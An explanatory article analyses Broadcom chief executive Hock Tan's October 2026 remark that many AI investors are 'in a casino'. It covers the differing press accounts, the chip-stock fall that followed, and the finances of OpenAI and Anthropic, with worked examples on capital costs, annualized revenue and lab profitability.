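# Hock Tan's October 2026 remark that many AI investors are "in a casino"

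## The Singapore panel and the companies behind it

On Monday 12 October 2026 Hock Tan, chief executive of the American chip company Broadcom, told a bank's conference in Singapore that "a lot of investors" in artificial intelligence (AI) "have no clue what they are investing in", and likened them to people in a casino. He also said that most companies using AI cannot find a return on what they spend, and that a shortage of money might limit the industry more than a shortage of chips. The remarks drew attention partly because Broadcom is, according to *‘They are in a casino’* (Osmonbekov, 2026), one of the biggest beneficiaries of the AI boom, with $16.7 billion of AI chip revenue in the three months to 2 August alone.

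### The conference

Hock Tan made the remark at the first DBS Asia Future Forward Conference. DBS is Singapore's largest bank, and about 700 of its corporate and wealth-management clients attended, according to a report from the day, 金融界's *AI重塑全球格局，首届星展亚洲前瞻峰会2026在新加坡举办* (2026). His audience therefore included both groups he complained about, investors and companies that buy AI. The program's theme was "Intentional AI", by which the bank meant using AI for a definite purpose and with results that a company can measure. The other speakers included Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, who spoke the same day, and the heads of TikTok and the fund manager Franklin Templeton.

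DBS had its own reasons for hosting the panel. Its chief executive, Tan Su Shan, told Lee (2026), in *Discussing the future of AI in Singapore and Asia*, that the bank wanted to become a trusted, neutral go-between for capital and AI projects across Asia. DBS already lends for data center construction and is a heavy user of AI itself. 金融界 reported that the bank estimates it gained about S$1 billion in value from data analytics and AI in 2025, across more than 430 uses.

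Hock Tan shared his panel with Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of Intel, and Tan Su Shan moderated. The fullest English account, *'Wasting money, spending tokens'* (Tan and Tan, 2026) in the Singapore daily The Business Times, gives the topic as the source of the next trillion dollars of investment in AI. That topic raises the question of whether investors will provide the money, and Hock Tan's comments on capital look less like an outburst when read as an answer.

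The date of 12 October is firm. Lee's preview gave it on 27 September, Tan and Tan's report appeared late on the evening of the 12th, and AsiaOne's *Reskilling and upskilling workers amid AI adoption* (2026) places the prime minister at the conference that Monday. The event could be confused with the Forbes Global CEO Conference the week before, where Tan Su Shan also spoke and the investor Ray Dalio warned of a "classic bubble". CNA's *‘Phenomenal’ amount of capital going into AI could be more spread out* (2026) covered that conference on 7 October.

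The panelists' exact words are harder to establish. An early version of DBS's event page, *Navigating Asia's Momentum*, lists Intel's chief executive among the speakers but not Broadcom's, and has no session program. A press release from DBS (2026) on 2 October names both men, but neither document helps establish their wording. On 13 October, MarketWatch was still asking Broadcom and DBS for a recording or a transcript (*Was Broadcom CEO bullish or bearish on AI?*, 2026). The quotations in circulation come from journalists, who picked different fragments of the conversation.

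### What Broadcom and Intel sell

Hock Tan has run the company since 2006, when it was called Avago. Avago bought Broadcom in 2016 and took its name. Broadcom sells business software and many kinds of chips. Deutscher (2026), in *Intel, Broadcom CEOs flag AI industry challenges at financial event*, describes its AI business as mainly network processors, which move data between the thousands of chips in a data center, and custom AI chips, which Broadcom calls XPUs.

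A custom AI chip is a processor designed for one customer's AI work. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, instead designs a graphics processing unit, or GPU, and sells the same product to any buyer. A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that run in parallel, and programmers can set them to train a language model, simulate the weather or render a film. That flexibility takes up space on the chip and uses electricity. A company can give up some flexibility if it knows exactly which calculations its models perform (mostly multiplying very large grids of numbers) and how much memory they need. Its engineers and Broadcom's design a chip around those calculations, and a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC of Taiwan, produces it.

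The drawback is that the customer pays the full design cost however many chips it needs. In a hypothetical case where the design costs $500 million and each finished chip replaces a GPU that would have cost $5,000 more, the customer breaks even at 100,000 chips. If it needs fewer, buying from Nvidia would have been cheaper. The customer also loses if its models change so much in the meantime that the chip no longer suits them. GPU buyers mostly avoid that risk.

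This is why the customers are few and very large. Most are hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centers, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. AI labs, which train the most capable ("frontier") AI models, have recently become customers too. 郑 (2026), in *博通、英特尔CEO警告资金成为AI扩张瓶颈，美股多只半导体股下跌*, names Google and OpenAI among the companies that develop chips with Broadcom. OpenAI's first such chip, which Broadcom helped design earlier in 2026, is for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Training, the process that produces the model, places different demands on the hardware. OpenAI also gets computing power from Nvidia, one of its shareholders, so using a custom chip doesn't necessarily mean replacing Nvidia's.

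Intel makes central processing units, the main general-purpose chips in most computers. Deutscher reports that it can fill only half of its orders because AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) need these chips to run their software tools. As recently as March 2025, Meyer (2025) described Intel as in "dire straits" because it had fallen behind in AI, and Broadcom was reportedly considering a bid for its chip-design business.

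### One dollar, from the customer to the lender

A law firm might pay an AI lab so that its lawyers can use a model to review contracts. The lab usually charges by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a 12,000-word contract is roughly 16,000 tokens. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, having the model read it once costs 8 cents. Having an agent reread the whole contract at each of fifty steps costs $4, before any discount for repeated text. Across all the firm's contracts and lawyers, these charges add up to an expense that somebody will have to justify.

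The defense is return on investment (ROI), the gain from a purchase compared with its cost. If the firm spends $100,000 on tokens in a year and saves $130,000 in wages, it gains $30,000 after costs, an ROI of 30%. If the lawyers finish earlier but the firm doesn't use the time saved to reduce payroll or earn more in client fees, it has no financial gain and loses the full $100,000.

The firm's dollar then counts as revenue at the lab. Labs and the reporters who cover them tend to quote annualized revenue, which is sales from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, this figure is well above what it took in over the past year. A lab whose monthly sales rose steadily from $500 million to $1 billion over a year took in about $9 billion that year, but its annualized revenue at the end is $12 billion, and both figures are before costs.

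Those costs are mainly for computing, which the lab needs both to run its current model for the law firm and to train the next one. Without a new model, the lab may soon lose the firm to a competitor. Some labs have begun to order chips of their own, but they rent much of their computing from hyperscalers and from smaller companies that specialize in data centers.

The owner of the data center has to buy land, buildings, cooling, power equipment and above all chips before it can rent anything out. This is capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived assets rather than on running costs such as wages and electricity. Much of this money goes to Nvidia, Broadcom, Intel and their competitor AMD, which in turn pay memory makers and the factories that produce the chips.

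The arrangement depends on outside money because the companies in it get paid at different times. The chip company is paid around delivery. The data center owner collects rent over several years, and the lab may wait even longer before its customers' payments exceed its spending on training. Shareholders and lenders cover the difference until then, and the interest or return they require is the cost of capital.

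A loan shows how much that cost matters. If a data center owner borrows an amount P at an interest rate r and repays it in n equal yearly installments, each installment is

P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

For $10 billion of chips over five years, the yearly payment is about $2.37 billion at 6% interest and about $2.57 billion at 9%. At the higher rate, the same chips have to earn 8% more each year to cover the loan. Either the lab pays more rent, the owner accepts a smaller profit, or nobody builds the data center. 金融界's *英特尔、博通CEO警告算力基础设施需求仍将超过供应，资金获取能力或成AI热潮主要制约* (2026) makes the same point about rising bond yields, which make it more expensive to finance data centers and chips for projects that may not pay off for years. Tan Su Shan, whose bank is at the lending end of this chain, also spoke of lenders' caution. She said the market was reassessing the risk of AI financing after a long stretch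 of heavy spending, according to 李's *博通CEO：许多AI投资者如同赌场赌徒，AI发展最大制约因素是资本*.

In practice, the companies' roles overlap. Google trains its own frontier models, runs its own data centers and designs chips with Broadcom, so money can pass through most of the chain without leaving the company. Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI and supplies it with computing power. 郑 noted that Broadcom was reportedly in early talks in October about raising $50 billion of debt to help OpenAI pay for custom chips, which would bring the chip supplier close to being a lender as well.

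### Where Hock Tan's claims fall

He had something to say about almost every link. In order, starting with the customer who pays for tokens:

- Most companies "cannot find any return on investment" from AI, he said in Tan and Tan's account, and are spending money on tokens while they try to understand it.
- On the labs, he took OpenAI's reported $50 billion of annualized revenue as a sign of large potential growth but, with training costs still keeping the company at a loss, not as proof that labs will become profitable.
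- Chip companies supply the "picks and shovels" of the boom and cannot sustain it alone, so its future depends on whether the labs can build frontier models that create a lot of value.
- Memory may stop being scarce in about a year, and wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips) in 2028 or 2029, with power supplies improving as new plant comes into use.
- Demand for computing as a whole will nevertheless exceed what the industry can supply, possibly until 2029 or 2030.
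- That demand could slow sharply, according to 李's report of the panel, if customers adopt advanced models more slowly than expected or if the models stop improving.
- At the far end of the chain, among those who finance all this, a lack of capital "might be the biggest constraint" on the industry, ahead of memory, chips or electricity.
- Many of the investors there do not understand what they have bought and set "very extreme expectations" for it, which is where the casino came in.

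## The casino remark, its two readings and the fall in chip stocks

Most readers encountered the casino remark through Bloomberg, whose quotation Osmonbekov later reproduced. "A lot of investors have no clue what they are investing in," Hock Tan said. They "set very extreme expectations", according to the same account, "only to find out that it's almost like they are in a casino". The opening "They" is the journalist's, so Tan may not have spoken the two fragments consecutively.

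Tan's wording was milder than the headlines, since he spoke of "a lot of" investors and said "almost like". Fortune's headline on Osmonbekov's article shortened this to "They are in a casino". MarketWatch, summarizing Bloomberg's report, dropped "a lot of" and wrote that AI investors are like casino gamblers. The word "gamblers" also came from reporters and does not appear in Bloomberg's quotation as Osmonbekov gives it.

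### Buyers or sellers

Most outlets, like Bloomberg, took the remark as a warning about people who invest in AI. 李, who relayed the Bloomberg and CNBC reports for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that evening, wrote that Hock Tan had said many investors lack a basic grasp of the technology they are betting on and still expect very high returns. But according to MarketWatch's paraphrase, the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報), a financial daily, reported that he was comparing casino gamblers to people who sell on short-term data, such as OpenAI's annualized sales figure, which had moved share prices the week before.

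An owner of AI shares would draw opposite conclusions from the two versions. If a careful estimate of future profits puts a share's value at $100, the gambler in Bloomberg's version paid $150 for it because everybody seems to be getting rich from AI, and the remark is a reason to expect the price to fall. In the Journal's version, the gambler sells the share at $80 because one sales figure disappointed, and the remark is a reason to hold or buy more.

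The quoted words fit Bloomberg's version better. Having "no clue what they are investing in" is a fault in people who have bought something, and the quotation doesn't mention selling. The second fragment also supports this reading, because the investors form their expectations first and discover they are in a casino only after they have invested. Tan and Tan quote Hock Tan making a very similar comparison about companies that buy AI, which he likened to a child who spends $10 in a game arcade in ten minutes and learns nothing. The child's mistake is to pay without understanding, which resembles investing with "no clue".

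A second Hong Kong report, *AI晶片需求續強 博通英特爾高層齊稱未見泡沫* (李思慧, 2026), from the news site METROHK, is also closer to Bloomberg than to the Journal. In it, Tan warns that investors know too little about the industry, as if they were entering a casino. People enter a casino to bet, so this too sounds like a remark about buyers.

Still, other parts of the conversation fit the Journal's version. Tan discussed OpenAI's sales on the panel and played them down. According to Osmonbekov, he said the sales figure "doesn't tell anything at this point" beyond the potential for growth, so he could easily have gone on to mock the people who trade on it.

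He had also seen such trading affect his own company. In June Broadcom reported record quarterly revenue of $22.19 billion, up 48% in a year, and its shares fell by as much as 15.9% in a day, according to 信報's *AI交易降溫丨博通遭拋售 分析員稱仍持樂觀態度*. The company had forecast $16 billion of AI chip sales for the following quarter, about three times the figure of a year earlier, but analysts had expected $17.2 billion. Investors were also worried that Google, its largest customer, had taken on Marvell as a second supplier. Actual sales were $16.7 billion, above Broadcom's forecast but below the analysts' June expectations. In September the shares closed lower after Broadcom predicted that its AI revenue would double in each of the next two fiscal years, according to a headline from 郑's outlet, Yicai. "Very extreme expectations" would be a fair description of both episodes, in which disappointed investors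 sold their shares.

The two versions could therefore both be partly right. Hock Tan may have complained about investors who don't understand what they own and then given the reaction to OpenAI's sales as an example. Bloomberg would then have reported only the complaint, and the Journal only the example. This is a guess, and only a recording could confirm it. MarketWatch requested a recording but published without it, and two days later Fortune was still taking the quotation from Bloomberg.

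Judging by his surviving words, Tan was criticizing people who buy into AI without understanding it. He still expected demand for AI to exceed supply for years. 李思慧 treated the two views as compatible. In METROHK, the casino comparison appears directly below the headline that both chief executives see no bubble.

### From Bloomberg to Fortune

On the evening of 12 October, journalists led with different parts of the same conversation. Bloomberg led on the comparison with gamblers and CNBC on the danger of a capital crunch. METROHK published its story at 6:10 p.m. Singapore and Hong Kong time. Bloomberg and CNBC had both published by 9:14 p.m., when 李's summary appeared on Wallstreetcn.

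Two Singapore newspapers published their own reports from the panel. 联合早报's *英特尔与博通高管：AI算力供应瓶颈短期难解* (2026), published at 9:30 p.m., opens with the shortage of computing and doesn't mention a casino. The paper also interviewed Lip-Bu Tan after the session, so it didn't lack access. The line may have seemed minor to people who heard the whole discussion. In the same report, Hock Tan is asked whether the industry has overbuilt, and answers that demand over the next two years already exceeds what suppliers can provide. He lists capital last among the bottlenecks, after memory, substrates (the base layers on which manufacturers mount chips), land and power, whereas CNBC reported that he called it possibly the biggest. The Business Times followed at 11:37 p.m. with Tan and Tan's story, which led with companies wasting money.

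Someone who read only one of these reports could have thought the panel was about reckless investors, scarce money, scarce chips or wasteful customers. Bloomberg's version seems to have spread most widely, perhaps because readers can understand it without knowing the industry.

By the next day, coverage of the remark included the fall in share prices. At 4:29 a.m. New York time on 13 October, MarketWatch published an article asking whether Hock Tan had been optimistic or pessimistic about AI. It presented the Journal's account alongside Bloomberg's, so English readers could see that the two disagreed.

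Fortune covered the remark on 15 October in an article by Osmonbekov, who credited the casino quotation to Bloomberg and the remark about capital to CNBC. The article's main addition was the contrast in its headline, between a company "making billions off the AI boom" and a chief executive who disparages the investors behind it. Osmonbekov supported this with Broadcom's earnings reports, which show about $68 billion of AI chip revenue since late 2023, roughly a quarter of it in the latest quarter. The article also connected the remark with Firmus, an Australian data center company that had abandoned its stock market listing on 9 October because too few investors wanted the shares at the price on offer, but 李 had already done so on the Monday. The next day, Nusca (2026) led Fortune's technology newsletter with the story, under the title *The problem with AI buyers (and investors)*.

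The contrast with Broadcom's profits made Tan's remark worth reporting again three days later. It affects how sincere the remark sounds, but not whether it was true. There is some reason to believe Tan meant it, since a supplier gains nothing obvious by insulting the people who finance its customers. But Broadcom's shares had dropped by up to 16% after a record quarter, so he would benefit if investors expected less.

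### The fall in chip stocks

On 12 October the Philadelphia semiconductor index, the usual measure of American-listed chip stocks, fell 2.7%, according to *브로드컴 CEO "AI 성장 걸림돌은 반도체 아닌 자본"* (박지은, 2026), an article on the Korean site iNews24. An exchange-traded fund that holds a similar basket of chip companies fell 3%, according to MarketWatch. The table takes ten companies' moves that day from 郑 and Intel's from 龙's *英特尔和博通CEO同日警告：资本已成AI最大瓶颈，ROI比芯片更短缺！*. The table's last column subtracts the index's move from each company's.

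| Company | Main business | Move on 12 October | Compared with the index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SanDisk | Flash memory | −5.97% | −3.3 |
| Arm | Processor designs | −4.15% | −1.5 |
| SK Hynix (US-listed shares) | Memory | −4.02% | −1.3 |
| Micron | Memory | −3.88% | −1.2 |
| Seagate | Hard drives | −3.8% | −1.1 |
| Intel | Central processing units | −3.20% | −0.5 |
| Western Digital | Hard drives | −2.6% | +0.1 |
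| AMD | Central processing units and GPUs | −2.28% | +0.4 |
| Broadcom | Custom AI chips and network chips | −1.88% | +0.8 |
| ASML | Machines for making chips | −1.69% | +1.0 |
| Nvidia | GPUs | −1.29% | +1.4 |

Selling continued on Tuesday 13 October. 박 reported that SK Hynix was down more than 7% and Samsung more than 5% during the morning in Seoul. Before the New York market opened that day, the chip fund had lost another 2% and Broadcom another 1%. The Korean falls partly repeat the American ones. SK Hynix trades in both cities, and Tuesday was Seoul investors' first chance to respond to Monday's 4% drop in New York, so adding the two figures would count some of the loss twice.

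For Broadcom these were modest losses. Its worst moment in June was more than eight times as large as its fall on 12 October.

### Whether the remark caused it

Reporters differed in how much they blamed the panel. 龙 wrote that the two chief executives had quickly set off a market reaction. MarketWatch noted only that people had cited Hock Tan's comments as a reason for the slump. 박 attributed the US decline to worry about AI and to profit-taking, or selling shares after a rise to secure the gain.

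The panel was reported early enough to have affected chip stocks. METROHK's story was online at 6:10 a.m. New York time, more than three hours before trading began there, and Bloomberg and CNBC also published their reports before the opening.

A standard way to look for the effect of news on one company is to take away what happened to the market as a whole:

company-specific move = share's move − index's move

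Subtracting the index's return from Broadcom's gives −1.9% − (−2.7%), or +0.8 percentage points. Broadcom's shares fell less than the sector on the day its chief executive had supposedly hurt them. However, this method works badly if the news concerns every company in the index. If Hock Tan frightened investors about AI in general, he also pulled the index down, and the subtraction hides part of his effect.

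Comparing the companies' losses is more helpful. Investors who heard a warning that AI spending would disappoint had a strong reason to sell Nvidia and Broadcom, whose growth depends heavily on that spending, but both fell less than the index. The five memory and storage companies in the table lost an average of 4.1%, against 2.4% for the other six.

The panel's forecasts for memory were much worse news for memory makers than the casino remark. Hock Tan thought the memory shortage might be over in about a year. According to 박, Lip-Bu Tan expected AI chips in general to stay scarce for two or three years but thought growth in memory might slow first. Memory makers can charge high prices while memory is scarce, so either forecast gave their shareholders a direct reason to sell. The forecasts could also explain why the losses in Seoul were so heavy, because Samsung and SK Hynix both rely on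 the fast memory in AI servers for their growth.

The memory forecasts don't explain why Arm, which designs processors, lost more than 4%, and neither man's reported comments gave an obvious reason for that. Profit-taking might also account for some of the pattern, if the companies that fell most had risen most beforehand.

Investors had an uneasy week before the panel. OpenAI's sales figure had moved the market, Ray Dalio had warned of a bubble, and Firmus had given up its listing. Intel's shares were under pressure by 7 October, according to a Wallstreetcn headline that day. ASML was due to report its results on Wednesday 14 October and TSMC the next day, and some investors prefer to hold fewer shares before such news. The remark may have mattered mainly because it seemed to confirm what nervous investors already suspected.

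Even if the panel did move prices, the casino remark may not have been the cause. Hock Tan also said that capital might be the industry's biggest constraint, and both 郑 and 박 put capital in their headlines. That comment is a more direct threat to chip companies, because their customers need money to order chips. Uninformed shareholders don't threaten those orders as long as they keep investing.

The panel probably added to a fall that had several other causes. But nothing in the share prices suggests that the casino remark mattered more than the comments on memory and capital, and Broadcom's relatively small loss is evidence against the idea that investors took the remark as an admission about Tan's own business. Share prices from Wednesday onward can't settle the matter either, because they would also reflect the results from ASML and TSMC.

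### Musk, Privorotsky and Richter

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, reposted an item about the remark on his social network, X, and added "No crying in the casino", as 龙 reported on 13 October. *不懂AI就投資！博通CEO批像賭徒 馬斯克酸「這句」*, an article from the Taiwanese broadcaster SET News (三立新聞網), took him to mean that people who make high-risk AI investments must accept the chance of losing money. His reply fits either reading of the remark, because investors can lose money both by overpaying and by selling in a panic. Musk had his own interest in the chip industry, as Intel had confirmed a few days earlier that it was going ahead with his "Terafab" chip project, according to the same Wallstreetcn headline that described Intel's shares as under pressure.

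Rich Privorotsky heads a European trading desk at Goldman Sachs for instruments, such as index funds, whose prices follow those of the underlying shares one for one. In a comment that MarketWatch published, he argued that Hock Tan's remark had been "taken wildly out of context" by the press. The context, he said, was that both companies still saw exceptionally strong demand for another two or three years, and potentially through 2030.

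He was right about the forecast, but that doesn't change the meaning of the casino remark. A person can believe both that chips will sell out until 2030 and that many shareholders have no idea what they own. Privorotsky didn't supply the sentences before and after the quotation, which would settle what Hock Tan meant. Privorotsky's employer, Goldman, also has an interest in investors' confidence. In August Nvidia named it as one of six partners in a plan to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure, 郑 reported.

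Wolf Richter, who writes the financial blog Wolf Street, defended the remark. In comments that MarketWatch quoted, he said that nobody yet knows how AI labs will make money, how businesses that use AI will profit from it, or what return the infrastructure will bring. He also said that financing all this is the biggest constraint. His argument applies whichever group of investors Hock Tan meant, because it concerns the investments themselves.

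The situation Richter describes is less like a casino than it sounds. A roulette player can work out the average loss on a bet before placing it (1/37 of the stake, on a wheel with a single zero). An investor in an AI lab can't calculate the average return, which might turn out to be a large gain. Uncertain returns are a reason to demand a low price or to invest only what one can afford to lose, but they don't show that the investment is bad.

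Privorotsky and Richter can both be right, since one was talking about demand for chips and the other about the return on them. Broadcom could sell everything it makes for years, but if the labs never earn more from their models than they spend on computing, the people who financed the purchases could still lose money.

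## OpenAI's $50 billion revenue figure and whether AI labs can make a profit

Hock Tan used OpenAI as an example of why fast-growing sales don't prove that AI labs can make a profit. Its annualized revenue had reached about $50 billion at the end of September, but Osmonbekov and Deutscher both quote Tan as saying that "for now it's still losing money because they're spending a lot on training". Tan still thought the revenue figure pointed to a workable business model.

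### Where the figure came from

The Financial Times first reported the $50 billion figure on Thursday 8 October, four days before the panel. Reuters confirmed it that day, citing a person familiar with the matter, in a story KSL published as *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. The figure corrected an earlier one of nearly $70 billion, which Axios had reported on 29 September in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) and other outlets had repeated.

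OpenAI's reported annualized revenue fell from $70 billion to $50 billion in nine days, mostly because of accounting differences, as Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods are legal and lead to the same profit. Some investors wanted an OpenAI figure they could compare with Anthropic's, and the $70 billion was an attempt to produce one.

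That $70 billion estimate looks generous. Anthropic's partners keep about 16% of each dollar they bring in, according to Reuters. Even if OpenAI's partners kept as much and handled all its sales, counting revenue Anthropic's way would raise $50 billion to only $59.5 billion ($50 billion ÷ 0.84). The estimate could reach $70 billion only if OpenAI kept a much smaller share of partner sales than Anthropic does, or if it included sales from which OpenAI receives nothing. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, relays a report that a single unnamed investor made the estimate after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that annualized revenue had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the higher figure to investors at a separate event, but a source told CNN that the figure hadn't come from OpenAI.

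Because OpenAI is private, people who own shares in its suppliers rely on leaked sales figures to judge whether it can pay for the computing it has ordered, so the correction affected share prices. Those orders come to about $750 billion by the end of the decade, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박정민, 2026). The new figure was 29% lower than the one investors had believed for nine days, which was a disappointment even though sales had just grown by 70% in three months. On 9 October Bloomberg reported a third figure, saying that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year.

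### Twelve times a good month

Annualized revenue of $50 billion means sales of about $4.2 billion a month, a pace OpenAI had only just reached in September.

The table shows an illustrative path for annualized revenue in 2026. It starts at $20 billion, the figure Reuters gives for the beginning of the year. Friar's 70% growth figure implies about $29.4 billion at the end of June. The path rises in a straight line between the known points and stays at $50 billion for the last quarter.

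| Quarter of 2026 | Annualized revenue at start | Annualized revenue at end | Revenue in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $20.0bn | $24.7bn | $5.6bn |
| Second | $24.7bn | $29.4bn | $6.8bn |
| Third | $29.4bn | $50.0bn | $9.9bn |
| Fourth | $50.0bn | $50.0bn | $12.5bn |
| Full year | | | $34.8bn |

On this path, OpenAI takes in about $35 billion in 2026, 30% less than the headline figure. The path is an estimate, but the table's $6.8 billion for the second quarter is close to the actual revenue of $6.7 billion reported by Reuters. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports 50% growth in the third quarter, which fits the table's rise of almost half.

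News of the flat fourth quarter came after the panel. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI ended November at roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below its internal target. To reach $70 billion by the end of December, it would have to grow 40% in a month. Shares in AI suppliers fell again on 4 December, after the Journal's report. CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centers, lost 12% that day and Nvidia lost 8%, though Nvidia's fall may also reflect its chief executive's difficult Senate hearing the day before.

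### Profit on each sale, loss overall

An AI lab's cost of serving customers rises with use, because generating more tokens takes more chips and electricity. The cost of training a model does not depend on how many people later use it. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, and the lab has to pay for training out of that remainder.

Take a hypothetical lab that sells $10 billion of tokens a year and spends $4 billion on running its models for customers. Its gross margin is 60%, so it makes 60 cents on each dollar of sales. It also spends $8 billion on training its next model and $1.5 billion on staff and everything else:

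operating profit = gross margin × revenue − training − other costs

= 0.6 × $10 billion − $8 billion − $1.5 billion = −$3.5 billion

This lab breaks even at sales of about $15.8 billion. If sales double to $20 billion and training costs stay the same, it makes a profit of $2.5 billion. If training costs also double, it loses $5.5 billion. Growth therefore helps only if gross profit rises by more than training costs do.

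A lab in this position can reasonably argue that training is an investment and that yearly accounts make its finances look worse than they are. A model that cost $8 billion to train and earns $12 billion in gross profit before its successor replaces it has paid for itself. The loss in the accounts comes from training the successor, which isn't on sale yet.

The defense fails if the successor sells badly, because a lab pays for training whether or not customers like the result. The Journal's sources blamed OpenAI's stalled revenue in the autumn at least partly on the poor reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2.

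### OpenAI's losses

In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Its operating loss, which excludes interest and gains or losses on investments, was $20.92 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that these figures come from audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Nearly half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest computing supplier.

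OpenAI expected to spend over $25 billion on training in 2026, which is more than 70% of that year's revenue on the illustrative path. This doesn't include the cost of serving customers. OpenAI doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030, according to the headline of a Fast Company article that Osmonbekov cites.

Landymore reports that OpenAI's operating loss was $13.5 billion in the latest quarter. If that was the third quarter and revenue was about $9.9 billion, OpenAI spent $2.36 for each dollar it took in, compared with $2.60 in 2025. Sales had multiplied, but costs had grown almost as fast. To break even at that level of spending, OpenAI would need about $94 billion in annualized revenue, even if serving the extra customers cost nothing.

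Hock Tan was right that OpenAI was losing money, but his explanation may be incomplete. Training costs of $25 billion a year average $6.25 billion a quarter, which is less than half of the $13.5 billion loss. The rest would have to come from serving customers (many of whom use ChatGPT for free), salaries and share awards, or other expenses. Training may also have cost much more than planned or been concentrated in that quarter. OpenAI hasn't published the breakdown that would settle this. If training accounts for less than half of the loss, OpenAI couldn't reach a profit just by training less.

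OpenAI can afford losses for a while. It now expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, more than it had planned, and a source told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. At this year's rate, that would last almost three years without new funding. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion round even after reducing the amount and its target valuation. The company now aims to go public in the first half of 2027 and is seeking a $1.25 trillion valuation from private investors, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

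OpenAI told the Journal that it is still at a very early stage of realizing the technology's economic potential. It also told Forlini that annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. Its advertising revenue is at $3 billion a year, according to 박정민. That revenue is growing but is still small compared with the company's losses.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic is the better test of whether a lab can make a profit, and its accounts are public. It filed them with the American securities regulator on 26 October, two weeks after the panel, and added third-quarter results on 2 November in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026). It went public later that month, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

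When Hock Tan spoke, outsiders had only leaked figures. Deutscher's report on the panel mentions two that the Financial Times had published in September. Anthropic's gross margin was above 80%, excluding training costs and the share of revenue it pays to sales partners, and the company was on course for a second straight quarter of positive adjusted operating income. Adjusted operating income leaves out some costs, chiefly the shares the company gives to employees.

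The filing supports the second claim. The table combines figures from *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra, with operating results from *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). The first-quarter computing cost is the nine-month total minus the costs for the other two quarters.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing costs | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating result |
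|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | $1.40 | −$1.7bn |
| Second | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | $2.08 | +$0.97bn |
| Third | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | $1.72 | −$0.57bn |

Computing costs here include training, so Anthropic came close to covering all its costs in the third quarter and more than covered them in the second. At the end of 2025 it had taken in only about 67 cents for each dollar spent on computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). A frontier lab can evidently earn enough to pay for its training, at least for one quarter.

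The adjusted measure turns the third-quarter loss into a profit of about $2.5 billion, a 15% margin. Of the $3.1 billion difference, $2 billion is for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares. The remaining $1.1 billion or so is mostly for employees' share awards. Leaving out the donations is defensible if they don't recur. Leaving out the share awards is harder to defend, because a company that stopped giving them would probably have to pay higher salaries.

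The 80% gross margin leaves out far more costs. Anthropic spent 48% of its second-quarter revenue on computing, which leaves 52%. More than 40% of its revenue comes through cloud partners, and a 16% cut of that takes away another 6 or 7 points. The remaining 45% or so is close to the 44% gross margin that PitchBook (2026) estimated for the same quarter from data on computing. Training and research probably account for most of the gap between 80% and 45%. If serving customers took at most 20% of revenue, at least 28% went on other computing. OpenAI plans to spend more than 70% of its estimated revenue on training, so the two companies are in very different positions even if both make money on each sale.

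Outsiders can't check the 80% directly. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic doesn't report how many tokens it processes or what each one costs, whereas oil producers must publish their average cost per barrel. They want regulators to require similar disclosures from AI labs.

The $104 billion net loss that Anthropic reported in the filing for the first nine months of 2026 matters less than it seems, because $94.3 billion of it came mainly from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. If an investor lends $100 on such terms and the promised shares come to be worth $200, the company has to record a $100 loss even though it hasn't paid anyone. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the same nine months.

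### Fixed costs and free customers

The more serious objection to Anthropic's figures is that they cover the past, while most of its computing bill is still to come. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September. That is slightly more than a year of sales at the third quarter's pace ($17 billion × 4 = $68 billion). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts these obligations with customers' freedom to leave at any time. According to Sacra, customers have contracted to pay Anthropic $13.8 billion, about a fifth of what it owes over those twelve months.

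Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that leases aircraft and has to pay for them whether or not it fills the seats. Anthropic usually orders computing 12 to 18 months ahead. It pays for idle chips if it orders too much, and if it orders too little, it has to rent more at short notice and at a higher price, as it did in the third quarter, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing. Its revenue rose 47% that quarter and its computing costs rose 77%.

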